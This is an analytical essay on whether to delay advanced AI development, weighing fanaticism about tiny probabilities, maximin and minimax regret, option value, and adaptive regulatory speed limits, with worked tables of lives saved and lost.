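Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, point out that there may be AI catastrophes nobody has thought of yet, so nobody can estimate their probabilities or losses. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to reveal neglected dangers and restrain excessive pessimism, since a vague fear may look less likely once somebody has to describe how it would happen.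 However, the underwriters would still be using judgement, with no claims history to check their estimates against. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends that policymakers express uncertainty in ways other than probabilities, and some decision rules, such as maximin, don't need probabilities.

### Which single changes reverse the verdict

Jones's answer to whether society should ever run a risky AI reversed when the annual extinction risk rose from 1 to 2 percent. The result of the accident example reverses just as easily. The table starts from two versions of that example, one with α at 1, where the one-year delay is not worthwhile, and one with α at 0.5, where it is. Each row changes one other assumption. The figures are in millions of lives, and the last three rows count any new harm from the delay as lives lost.

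When α is 1, a 1 percent chance that an accident kills everyone is enough to justify the delay, but more than tripling the delay's effect on the probability of an accident is not. When α is 0.5, the verdict depends more on whether the delay prevents the largest accidents and whether it creates new dangers.

| Single change | Starting from α = 1 | Starting from α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 saved, 6.2 lost: go ahead | 18 saved, 6.2 lost: delay |
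| Future people count 1,000-fold | 101 saved, 6.2 lost: reversed | 9,070 saved, 6.2 lost: same |
| A separate 1% chance that an accident kills everyone | 9.2 saved, 6.2 lost: reversed | 26 saved, 6.2 lost: same |
| AI would prevent only a hundredth of deaths | 1 saved, 0.6 lost: reversed | 18 saved, 0.6 lost: same |
| AI would prevent all deaths | 1 saved, 62 lost: same | 18 saved, 62 lost: reversed |
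| The delay lowers the accident's probability by 35 points | 3.5 saved, 6.2 lost: same | 63 saved, 6.2 lost: same |
| The delay lowers the accident's probability by 3 points | 0.3 saved, 6.2 lost: same | 5.4 saved, 6.2 lost: reversed |
| The delay prevents only accidents that kill fewer than 100 million | 0.5 saved, 6.2 lost: same | 1 saved, 6.2 lost: reversed |
| The delay has a 2% chance of becoming permanent | 1 saved, 22.6 lost: same | 18 saved, 22.6 lost: reversed |
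| The delay adds 0.2 points to the risk of extinction by other routes | 1 saved, 22.6 lost: same | 18 saved, 22.6 lost: reversed |

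## Is it fanatical to let a tiny probability decide?

When α was 1 in the accident example, counting future people was enough to justify the delay, even though only one accident in 8,200 would kill everyone. Many people suspect a calculation has gone wrong when something so unlikely decides it. Philosophers call the extreme form of this reasoning fanaticism. The charge is weak if the lives of people alive today would already justify the delay. It is stronger if the argument depends on astronomical numbers of future people, and it applies equally to some arguments for haste.

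### Dyson's Wager

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines a fanatic as someone who believes that, for any probability above zero, however small, and any finite amount of value, however large, there is some bigger finite prize for which that tiny chance is better than having the original amount for certain. Giving something up to avoid a risk of one in 10,000 therefore doesn't make someone a fanatic.

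Wilkinson illustrates the view with Dyson's Wager, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A donor has $2,000. One charity would use it to buy bednets, which would certainly save one person from malaria. Another would study how to run human minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the very distant future. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but it has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many happy lives. If the value of an outcome is the total well-being in it, the research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100. That would still be true if the bednets saved a billion people, or if the number of future lives were finite but large enough.

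### A thousand small steps

People can also arrive at fanaticism without starting from expected value. Suppose someone can either save one life for certain or take a 99 percent chance of saving ten. Most people would take the chance. Each further trade multiplies the number of lives by ten and reduces the probability of success by 1 percent of its current value. After 1,000 trades in total, the chance of saving anyone is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Someone who accepts every trade because each looks like a great improvement gives up saving one life for certain and will almost certainly save no one.

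Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, tell a similar story about a dying person with a ticket for one more year of life. The devil offers a ticket for ten times as long with a 0.1 percent lower chance of working, and then repeats the offer. After 50,000 trades, the ticket has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value risky options has at least one of three unattractive features:

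- **Recklessness:** this is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- **Timidity:** some slight fall in the probability of a prize is too much for any increase in its size to make up for.
- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Every trade can then be an improvement even though the last ticket is no better than the first.

They focus on the choice between recklessness and timidity. Timidity has strange results, though it may sound like ordinary caution. Suppose a machine has a 10 percent chance of switching on and saving 1,000 people. A timid person might refuse to exchange it for a machine with a 9.9 percent chance of saving any number of people, however large. But an engineer could turn the first machine into the second in small steps. The first change is clearly an improvement: when the machine switches on, it now saves 10,000 people,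 except that one time in a hundred it saves only 999. The next change raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998. After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. The timid person has to reject at least one of these changes, although each multiplies the likely number of survivors by ten and risks at most one life.

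### The case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson admits that fanaticism is counterintuitive but thinks avoiding it is worse. He begins by questioning people's intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

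His most striking argument concerns events that nobody can change. Suppose a donor rejects fanaticism and prefers saving one life for certain to a tiny chance of saving a vast number. If value is a total, the value of the whole world also depends on how well life went in ancient Egypt, which the donor doesn't know. If this uncertainty is very wide, with a fat tail, it affects how likely each donation is to bring the world's total up to a given target. Saving one life for certain matters only if everything else falls short of the target by less than one life, which is extremely unlikely when the uncertainty is so wide. The long shot rarely succeeds, but when it does, it makes up for almost any shortfall. With enough uncertainty, the long shot is more likely to reach every possible target, and it is hard to deny that such an option is better. The donor therefore has to switch to the long shot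 merely because of doubts about ancient Egypt.

The problem gets worse if research could remove the doubt. Wilkinson uses the example of the ancient Indus Valley civilisation, about which archaeologists still have much to learn. The donor knows in advance that they would go back to preferring the sure life whatever the research found, yet they must prefer the long shot until the research is finished.

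Fanatics have a similar difficulty. Beckstead and Thomas describe a gamble with a one-in-two chance of some prize, a one-in-four chance of a much larger prize, a one-in-eight chance of a larger one still, and so on forever. If each prize is large enough, a reckless person values the gamble above every prize it could pay. After winning any prize, this person would trade it for a ticket to an identical gamble. The reckless person knows this before playing, but has no reason to prefer the second ticket to the first. Wilkinson's argument is good evidence that rejecting fanaticism has a drawback, but it doesn't show that accepting fanaticism has a smaller one.

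### Ceilings and thresholds

One way to avoid fanaticism is to cap value. In Jones's models, setting γ to 2 caps the value of each person's consumption. But it doesn't limit the number of people, so the total well-being of everyone who might ever live still has no cap. Avoiding fanaticism about extinction would require capping that total, so additional happy lives would have to count for less as their number grew.

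Beckstead and Thomas object that if value has a ceiling, the importance of helping people depends on how much good already exists elsewhere. If civilisations in remote galaxies had flourished for long enough, the world might be so close to the ceiling that rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would add almost no value. A ceiling also requires extreme caution about taking risks to make good outcomes better. Suppose a coin toss gives someone ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If ten billion years is close enough to the ceiling, the person should refuse an increase in the prize to 10^80 years if it meant one more second of misery on tails.

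Another approach is to ignore improbable outcomes. Wilkinson notes that the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon endorsed a fixed probability below which people may ignore an outcome. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019) argues for treating very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake, because people who always maximise expected utility can end up needlessly poor and close to death.

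A simple threshold is unreliable because its results depend on how people describe the possibilities. A 1 percent risk of catastrophe is well above a threshold of one in 10,000, but an analyst could divide it into 1,000 scenarios, each with a probability of one in 100,000, and ignore them all. Barrington (2022) adds in *Deontological decision theory* that people who ignore every risk below a threshold become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one.

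Tail discounting avoids the first of these problems because it ignores a fixed share of the best and worst outcomes, such as 0.01 percent at each end, however anyone describes them. But it still has a sharp cutoff. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a chance of creating 10^80 lives would be no better than a chance of creating one life if the first probability were just below the threshold and the second just above it.

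Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, proposes ignoring outlandish possibilities instead of improbable ones. He considers an outcome outlandish if it happens only under theories of the world that a person scarcely believes. In one of his examples, a stranger asks him for his pocket change and promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In another, a warlord asks for the same money and promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in exactly a week. Both payoffs are very unlikely, but only the magic would force people to abandon their best understanding of the world.

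By this test, an AI catastrophe is not outlandish to anyone who gives even a few percent credence to the theories that predict it. The chance that one short delay will prevent the catastrophe is then more like the chance of snow, improbable but not outlandish. Someone who thinks AI takeover is science fiction could still ignore it. Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* similarly distinguishes low objective chances from low credences that reflect doubt about how the world works. Under both approaches, the decision depends on which theories of AI deserve serious belief, and the forecasters disagree about that.

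### Small risks and small changes in risk

In surveys, many AI researchers put the total risk at 5 percent or more, which is far above any threshold for ignoring improbable outcomes. But one short delay may change that risk only slightly. Suppose a year's delay lowers the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points and shorter delays lower it in proportion. Anthropic's six-week postponement may delay AI by about three days, which would then lower the risk by about 1 in 6,000. The table counts only people alive today and assumes that AI would prevent every death.

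| Length of delay | Fall in risk | Expected lives saved from catastrophe | Lives lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 in 50 | 164 million | 62 million |
| Six weeks | 1 in 430 | 19 million | 7 million |
| Three days | 1 in 6,100 | 1.3 million | 0.5 million |
| One hour | 1 in 438,000 | 19,000 | 7,000 |

Every delay in the table saves more than twice as many expected lives as it loses, because both columns shrink at the same rate as the delay gets shorter. None of these results depends on counting future people. The three-day figure of 1 in 6,100 is also larger than many of the risks that governments use to estimate the value of a statistical life. Anyone who rejects the three-day delay because its effect is too small would also have to reject much ordinary safety regulation.

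*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) quotes a calculation by Bostrom that is much more vulnerable to the charge of fanaticism. Bostrom estimates that an interstellar civilisation could support at least 10^52 human lives in digital form. Even if this estimate had only a 1 percent chance of being right, he calculates, lowering existential risk by one part in 10^20 would save 10^30 expected lives. No government could tell whether a policy had changed the risk by so little, or even whether the policy had raised or lowered it.

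Tarsney argues that most real decisions are about small changes in a middling probability. A vote, for example, usually raises a candidate's already reasonable chance of winning slightly, rather than turning certain defeat into a tiny chance of victory. The usual remedies for fanaticism do little in such cases. If the risk of extinction is 5 percent, ignoring the worst 0.01 percent of outcomes removes only one five-hundredth of that risk, and a change in the rest still counts in full. A ceiling on value doesn't reliably help either. If humanity will probably survive and flourish, the world will probably end up near the ceiling. A sure benefit would then add very little, so preventing extinction may look even more important by comparison.

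Someone could also ignore small changes in risk. Tarsney proves that anyone who always does so will have circular preferences, provided that every outcome can be improved on and that a better outcome for certain beats a worse one for certain. For example, a government might always prefer a new medical treatment to a one-in-1,000 reduction in the risk of extinction. It would accept one treatment after another, even if each added one in 1,000 to the risk. After 1,000 treatments, extinction would be certain. The government would have preferred each step to the one before, but it would much rather be back at the start, where everyone survives without the treatments.

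Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should take a middle position. They may have no settled preference between a sure benefit and a small change in risk, and may choose either. To keep their choices from forming a cycle, they treat each choice as a preference that later choices must respect. In the example, this stops the government from accepting the last treatment, but by then the risk could already be 99.9 percent. Tarsney concedes that taking the view this far might be unreasonable, though not obviously irrational. Consistency alone is therefore weak protection against accumulating risk. A government would also need a limit on how much risk it would accept for a given benefit, such as the rate in the break-even condition.

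### One delay or a whole policy

Some people would still ignore a three-day delay, arguing that it almost certainly makes no difference. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, examines this argument using a $10,000 donation to AI safety that lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 10 billion. There are three possibilities: the catastrophe happens with or without the donation, it happens in neither case, or the donation prevents it. A donor who ignores the last possibility because it is so unlikely will conclude that the donation achieves nothing and that the money is better spent on bednets.

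The same reasoning, applied to AI policy with a threshold of one in 1,000, implies that every three-day delay is worthless. But 122 such delays add up to a year, which lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. A government could then favour a one-year pause but reject each of the three-day extensions that made it up.

Kosonen finds it arbitrary to divide the possibilities according to whether the donation makes a difference. Dividing them by how good the outcomes are seems less arbitrary, but then a donor may ignore an effect that is quite likely, because it can happen in many slightly different ways, each very unlikely. This approach can also break the rule that an option is better if it is never worse and sometimes better. Kosonen also calculates that the donation doesn't need an astronomically large future population to be worthwhile. Bednets would save about 2.5 people for the same money,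 so the donation does as much good if about 25 billion people would otherwise lose their chance to live. With a steady population of 11 billion, humanity would need an expected future of only about 265 years.

Philosophers disagree about whether to judge choices singly or together. Monton points out that people live only once, so they may never make enough gambles for the wins to make up for the losses. Wilkinson replies that many people's choices together determine how well the world goes, so it makes sense to ask which policy they should all follow. This reply is weaker for extinction than for charity. If thousands of donors each fund an unlikely cure for a different disease, some will probably succeed, but thousands of short delays all affect the same catastrophe, which either happens or doesn't. Even the full year's delay in the example has a 98 percent chance of making no difference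 to whether it happens. The better reason for judging the delays together is that they lower the risk by a total of 2 percentage points, and nobody should ignore a one in 50 risk that everyone will die.

It therefore makes sense for people who will face the same choice repeatedly to judge the whole policy. They must then add up the losses too, which come to 62 million lives for the year. But a company that delays alone can't count the effect of a joint year-long pause unless its own delay makes others more likely to follow.

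On average, the three-day delay adds about a 1 in 16,000 chance that a person dies before AI arrives, and removes about a 1 in 6,000 chance that they die in a catastrophe. The delay can still look fanatical, because half a million people would almost certainly die waiting while it would almost certainly prevent nothing. But those deaths look certain only when the risk is added up over 8.2 billion people. If each person ignored probabilities below 1 in 10,000, they would ignore the added risk of dying while waiting but still count the reduced risk of catastrophe. The balance is different for old and sick people, whose risk of dying in any three days is much higher than average.

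### Fanaticism in favour of haste

The devil's tickets offer longer life, which is also the main benefit of superintelligence in Bostrom's model of people alive today. Someone who has 40 years left and wants to maximize their expected years of life should trade those 40 years for a one-in-a-million chance of living more than 40 million years. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years is far smaller, but this reasoning sets no limit on how long a life someone could promise.

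Wealth can have the same effect. In Jones's model with log utility, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, and finite increases can justify large risks too. If a year of life today is worth six years of consumption, as Jones assumes, and people would otherwise stay at today's standard of living, then consumption must rise to at least e^(6x/(1 − x)) times today's level to justify a risk x. For a 99 percent risk, that is about 10^258 times, far beyond anything an economy could produce. For a 90 percent risk, it is about 3 × 10^23 times. For a 50 percent risk, it is only about 400 times, which some people think advanced AI could eventually deliver. If γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and no increase in consumption would justify any of these three risks.

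People who are unsure which moral theory is right can't easily avoid the problem. They might treat moral theories like uncertain facts and maximise expected utility across them. Beckstead and Thomas show that, under a few plausible assumptions, anyone who does this and gives any credence at all to a reckless theory will have reckless preferences themselves. They suggest this may be a reason to doubt that way of combining theories.

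The reasoning is most extreme when the possible gain is infinite. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless people will almost inevitably prefer any chance of an infinite gain, however small, to any finite good. They imagine distant descendants who could use their resources to build a utopia, and who are nearly sure that infinite value is impossible. If these descendants were reckless, they would probably spend nearly everything on looking for infinite value instead, and keep looking until they were completely certain that the search was hopeless.

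In a decision about delay, the 62 million people who die in a year and the 8.2 billion who might die in a catastrophe would then matter little by comparison. The choice would depend on whether waiting raised or lowered the chance of an infinitely good future. Supporters of delay could argue that extinction would rule out such a future, and supporters of haste could say the same about a permanent ban. Under this reasoning, a difference of one part in 10^20 between those two effects would settle the question, and nobody can estimate them that precisely.

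## Should the worst case decide when probabilities are unknown?

Expected value can't settle a choice if nobody can say how likely the outcomes are. Forecasts of the risk from AI range from well under 1 percent to 75 percent, and some critics think none of them should count. One response is to stop arguing about probabilities and guard against the worst outcome. This is sensible when a precaution has only minor downsides and can't cause a disaster of its own. But delaying AI might cause one, in which case the decision depends on which disaster is more likely.

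### Choosing without probabilities

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can put a number on the chance of each outcome, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they can list the outcomes but have no basis for the numbers. John Maynard Keynes gave the price of copper twenty years ahead as an example of uncertainty, and wrote of such matters, "We simply do not know." The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, suggests that the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years may be another example, since it is hard to see what would justify choosing 10 percent over 40 percent.

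Sunstein also describes "bounded" uncertainty, in which people know a range for the probability but nothing about where in the range it lies. A break-even test may still work then. If a one-year delay would lower the risk of extinction by between 1 and 5 percentage points, it passes the test, because even the low end exceeds both earlier thresholds, 0.076 and 0.76 points. If the delay could do anything from raising the risk by 1 point to lowering it by 5, the test is inconclusive.

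Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, can be used when probabilities are unknown because it doesn't require them. Minimax regret doesn't require them either. It is the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between what a person gets and what the best choice would have given them in the same situation. Sunstein's "Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle", a looser idea that maximin might support, is to take elaborate precautions against potentially horrific risks even if nobody can estimate their probability.

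People could also treat every possibility as equally likely, but Sunstein considers this arbitrary. The answer depends on how they divide up the possibilities. If they split "AI is dangerous" into "AI is dangerous because criminals steal it" and "AI is dangerous because it escapes control", the danger counts twice.

### When defenders accept worst-case reasoning

Sunstein describes an argument for maximin by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, which begins with a choice between two options. The first will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the second will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. You might choose the first if you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million, but if you know nothing about the odds, the second looks much more sensible.

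Gardiner doesn't recommend maximin for every decision. He takes three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people choosing care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could lead to outcomes that people can hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, not merely imaginable. He thinks climate change meets these conditions, partly because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. He says genetically modified crops meet them too, an example that Sunstein thinks now looks badly out of date. This example shows that a threat can seem to meet Gardiner's conditions when a technology is new but look much less serious later.

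Extinction is clearly an outcome people can hardly accept, and forecasters' disagreement suggests that we lack reliable probabilities. The condition that people care little about the gains they give up is harder to meet. In the earlier worked example, a six-week delay loses 0.7 million lives if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, while a ten-year delay loses 620 million if AI would prevent all of them. The first loss is small compared with 8.2 billion lives, though not to the people who die. No one could say that people care little about the second. Gardiner's argument therefore supports a short delay much better than a long one, and it is weaker for people who expect AI to do more good.

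### A small decision table

Suppose 0.1 percent of the people now alive would die because of a delay. In the worked example, that is the loss from waiting about 16 months if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, or about seven weeks if it would prevent all of them. The table shows the loss from each option as a percentage of the people now alive, with the regret in brackets.

| What turns out to be true | Proceed | Delay |
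|---|---|---|
| AI is safe | 0 (regret 0) | 0.1 (regret 0.1) |
| AI is dangerous and the delay fixes it | 100 (regret 99.9) | 0.1 (regret 0) |
| Delay leads to disaster and proceeding does not | 0 (regret 0) | 100 (regret 100) |

If only the cases in the top two rows are possible, the worst result of proceeding is that everyone dies, and the worst result of delaying is a loss of 0.1 percent. Delaying is therefore the maximin choice. It is also the minimax regret choice, because its largest regret is 0.1, compared with 99.9 for proceeding.

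The two rules would lead to different choices if delay caused far more deaths. Under maximin, we would delay even if that were certain to kill 99 percent of people now alive, because the worst case without delay is that everyone dies. Under minimax regret, we would reject any delay that killed more than 50 percent. There is little reason to accept either limit, but the 99 percent case shows why Gardiner needs the condition about gains.

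The bottom row adds the possibility that delay itself leads to disaster, for example by handing the lead to a more reckless developer. Everyone might then die under either option, so maximin ranks them equally. The largest regret is 99.9 from proceeding and 100 from delaying, so minimax regret favours proceeding by 0.1, which is the gain forgone by delaying. The rule would give the same answer even if the bottom row were a thousand times less likely than the middle one.

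Probabilities can break the tie. Let a be the chance that AI is dangerous and the delay fixes it, and b the chance that delay leads to a disaster that proceeding would have avoided. Proceeding has an expected loss of 100 × a. Delaying has an expected loss of 100 × b, plus 0.1 if that disaster doesn't happen. Delay is better when

a − b > 0.001 × (1 − b)

or when a exceeds b by about 0.1 percentage points. This is the break-even condition again, with a − b as the net risk change. If b is 1 percent, a has to be more than about 1.1 percent. People who can't estimate either number may still be able to judge which is larger, and that is nearly all they need to know when the forgone gain is this small.

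Maximin also ranks the two options equally if the delay might fail. If AI is dangerous and a delay of this length achieves nothing, everyone dies either way. That possibility makes the worst outcome the same for both options, even if nobody thinks delay could do harm. Minimax regret works better here, because both options have zero regret when nothing could have helped.

Defenders of maximin can answer that the bottom row isn't realistic enough to count. That may be right about a six-week pause by one company, but it is much harder to defend when the pause is long and requires worldwide surveillance or lets rivals take over. Either way, they have to judge how plausible the disaster is, which is a rough judgement of probability.

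### When eliminating the worst case is a mistake

Sunstein defends maximin against two common objections. Economists have argued that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow it, because following it means giving up any gain to avoid the slightest chance of the worst outcome. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes people know the chance is slight, and under true uncertainty they don't. Milton Friedman denied that such uncertainty exists, arguing that people's choices reveal the probabilities they act on. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but this doesn't mean that the dogs know the odds.

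He grants much of two other objections. One is that people need no special principle to justify eliminating the worst case when doing so is nearly free, but real precautions usually have large costs. The other is that true uncertainty is rare in regulation, where officials can usually put some range on a probability.

Sunstein concludes that eliminating the worst case is sometimes a mistake, particularly if it imposes large burdens or risks, gives up large benefits or possible "miracles", or creates new dangers of unknown probability. Delaying AI could do all of these. Sunstein says that eliminating AI's worst cases would sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

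Sunstein proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people lose by avoiding it. Suppose that, compared with a ban, allowing a new technology could bring net benefits of up to $2 billion a year or a net loss of up to $10 million. Following maximin would mean banning it. But if society can easily bear a loss of $10 million, it makes more sense to allow the technology. When two options have similar worst cases but one has a far better best case, Sunstein would choose that one.

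This approach helps if we consider only the top two rows of the table, where the possible losses are 100 and 0.1. It stops helping once we include the bottom row, because both options can then lead to the same disaster and have almost the same best case.

Following maximin for every hazard would also exhaust a society's resources. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability, and as many lesser hazards whose probabilities it knows. If eliminating even one potential catastrophe uses up the budget, nothing is left for the lesser hazards, including some with a 90 percent chance of happening. This problem is real because AI competes with pandemics, nuclear war and climate change for the same money and political attention.

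Despite these doubts, Sunstein ultimately accepts strong protective measures against genuine catastrophes of unknown probability, including those from AI, when it would be imprudent to wait and learn. He is willing to tolerate some excessive precautions as a result. Excessive precaution is easier to accept when it means safety rules than when it means a delay that would lead to millions of deaths.

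### Maximin in AI regulation

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, an article on the legal website Lawfare, Tokson (2024) argues that AI is a prime example of a technology for which maximin is appropriate. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that forecasts of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson replies that governments already regulate in response to dangers they can't quantify precisely, such as climate change and pandemics. If regulating AI reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, he thinks governments should do it now instead of waiting for better estimates.

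Tokson does use probabilities, however. He relies on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or something equivalent. He also thinks people can estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that researchers build extremely capable AI, that it has goals contrary to human interests, and that it then destroys humanity. Someone who accepts those estimates can put them into the break-even condition and has little need for maximin.

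He also concedes that regulation could be unjustified if the benefits lost because of it probably outweigh the harms it prevents. This matters more for delay than for the policy he has in mind. His example of a good first step is SB 1047, a proposed California law with basic safety requirements for frontier AI developers. Society would lose far fewer benefits from such requirements than from stopping development, so they come closer to meeting Gardiner's condition about gains.

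### The case for using numbers anyway

*Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that officials should estimate probabilities even for extreme risks. It proposes an amendment to Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget's guidance to federal agencies on analysing the costs and benefits of new rules.

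Phillips-Robins's main argument is that doing nothing about a danger also implies a judgement about probabilities, so officials should make that judgement openly and try to improve it. This resembles the earlier reply to critics of forecasting. It is a good reason to write the numbers down, but it doesn't answer Sunstein's point that there may be no evidence for them.

The paper's practical objections are stronger. In one example, a new heart drug would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001 percent chance of a major safety problem that the trials missed. Maximin would reject it. A defender could apply maximin only to sufficiently plausible threats, but Phillips-Robins replies that officials would have to use probabilities to decide which threats qualify. A rule against catastrophic risk can also forbid both acting and not acting. Research on dangerous viruses could cause a pandemic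 or help to stop one, and AI might cure terrible diseases or destroy humanity. Since no policy makes a pandemic impossible, maximin also can't help officials choose among the policies that make one less likely.

Phillips-Robins thinks that if an agency's analysis depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, the agency should make a convincing case in words as well as numbers. An estimate that a policy will save ten lives may be believable, but an estimate that it will save billions may mean the calculation is wrong.

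OMB issued a new version of the circular in November 2023. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, it applied to proposed rules from March 2024. OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, as an executive order required (White House, 2025). Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, argues in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that the guidance still needs updating.

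The reinstated text suggests that agencies short of data consider deferring a decision until they can study the matter more, and it warns that deferring has drawbacks too. This advice is hard to apply to AI because an agency that defers a rule lets companies keep building. Waiting to regulate and waiting to build are therefore opposite policies, and supporters of either can call it the cautious way to gather information. The circular also covers only agency regulations, so it would not govern a treaty or a company's own decision to pause.

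### Why irreversible harm favours waiting

People can make up for some of the time lost to a delay. Those who survive it still get AI's benefits later, and developers may catch up on some of the missed progress, although people who die waiting get nothing. After extinction, nobody is left to correct the mistake. When one choice is easier to undo than the other, postponing the irreversible one until more is known has an advantage, which economists call option value.

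A delay can have option value even if it doesn't make AI safer, because researchers may discover that a system is dangerous in time for people to abandon it. Suppose a new system has a 2 percent chance of killing everyone, and a delay gives researchers a chance s of discovering the danger before launch. If people would then abandon the system, the delay lowers the risk by 2 × s percentage points. If waiting loses 0.1 percent of present lives, s has to be 5 percent for the benefit to equal the loss. If waiting loses 0.76 percent, as a year's wait would for an AI that would prevent every death, s has to be 38 percent. This calculation leaves out false alarms and anything people lose by going without the abandoned system. If researchers can't learn anything, or people would launch the system whatever they learned, the option is worth nothing and the delay only loses lives.

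The size of this effect depends on how people learn. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that they learn simply by seeing time pass without a disaster. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but has a 20 percent chance of turning out to be disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, so the estimated chance that the technology is disastrous falls with each year that passes without one. By the paper's formula, it falls to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. When a disaster comes, each sector using the technology has a one-in-two chance of being unable to give it up, and those that can't suffer damage worth one to five times their output.

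The planner in this model is neutral about risk but still adopts the technology slowly, starting with the sectors where it could do least damage. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. The planner adopts a faster-improving technology more slowly partly because its potential damage grows along with its abilities. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them.

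Those long waits depend heavily on how productive the new technology is at the start. The model assumes it begins no better than the old one, so waiting forgoes almost no benefit at first. With 2.6 percent growth, the formula implies that no sector should adopt it for about 18 years. If it were 50 percent more productive from the start, about 12 percent of sectors should adopt it immediately, and full adoption would take about 29 years instead of 43. The model also assumes that the economy keeps running after a disaster and that some sectors can recover, so its figures can't be used to decide how long to wait when the danger is extinction.

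### When learning requires use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that people may discover some harms only by using AI. A laboratory can test a drug or a building material well because conditions there resemble those outside. It is much harder to test how a social media algorithm will change people's behaviour, or how schools will adapt when pupils can get AI to do their homework.

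Gans's model has two periods. In the first, society decides how widely to use AI, and the more widely it uses AI, the more likely it is to discover any harm. In the second, it decides whether to expand that use. For comparison, Gans considers "lab learning", in which the chance of discovering harm doesn't depend on use.

The table applies the model to an AI whose harm, if it is harmful, is four times its benefit. The second period counts 90 percent as much as the first, and laboratories have a 50 percent chance of discovering harm. The figures show the share of possible use that society should allow in the first period. They come from solving the model directly, because some formulas in Gans's manuscript contain slips, but they agree with the pattern it reports.

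| How society learns | 20% chance that AI is harmful | 28% chance that AI is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't learn | 100% | 0% |
| Through use, and it can stop later | 100% | 100% |
| Through use, and it can't undo what it has adopted | 69% | 42% |
| In the laboratory, and it can stop later | 100% | 0% |
| In the laboratory, and it can't undo what it has adopted | 0% | 0% |

Without learning, AI is worth using only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. If society can learn through use and then stop, it should try the AI even at 28 percent, because any harm would last only one period. If it can't stop, it should try the AI on a smaller scale. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for waiting corresponds to the bottom row, where laboratories can find the danger and adoption is permanent. They acknowledge that early use might speed up learning but leave that to future work.

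Gans's argument is strongest for harms that people can survive and correct, such as misinformation or lost jobs, which are the harms he mainly discusses. If the first clear sign of danger is that everyone dies, no one will be left to use the information. Learning through use can help prevent extinction only if milder failures come first and people recognise what they mean.

Some learning of this kind continues during a pause at the frontier, because people still use existing models and can discover how they affect schools, elections and computer security. But they can't observe how a more capable system behaves, and Bostrom's case for pausing late rests on the value of studying that system before launch. This makes it important to distinguish building a system from releasing it. A company could test a new model in a secure laboratory before releasing it to the public, provided that building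 and testing it isn't already the dangerous step.

### A limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale it back down. Both the company and the regulator learn as the scale grows and as time passes, but the company may know more. It may also be too keen to take risks, because it gets an outsized share of the gains or because others bear much of the harm.

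They recommend an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology itself, using only its own information, and forbids the company to go further. Up to that cap, the company chooses freely and pays no tax. The cap rises after good news and can stop rising after bad news. An earlier paper by the same economists, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), reached a similar result for caps that tighten or loosen as the regulator learns.

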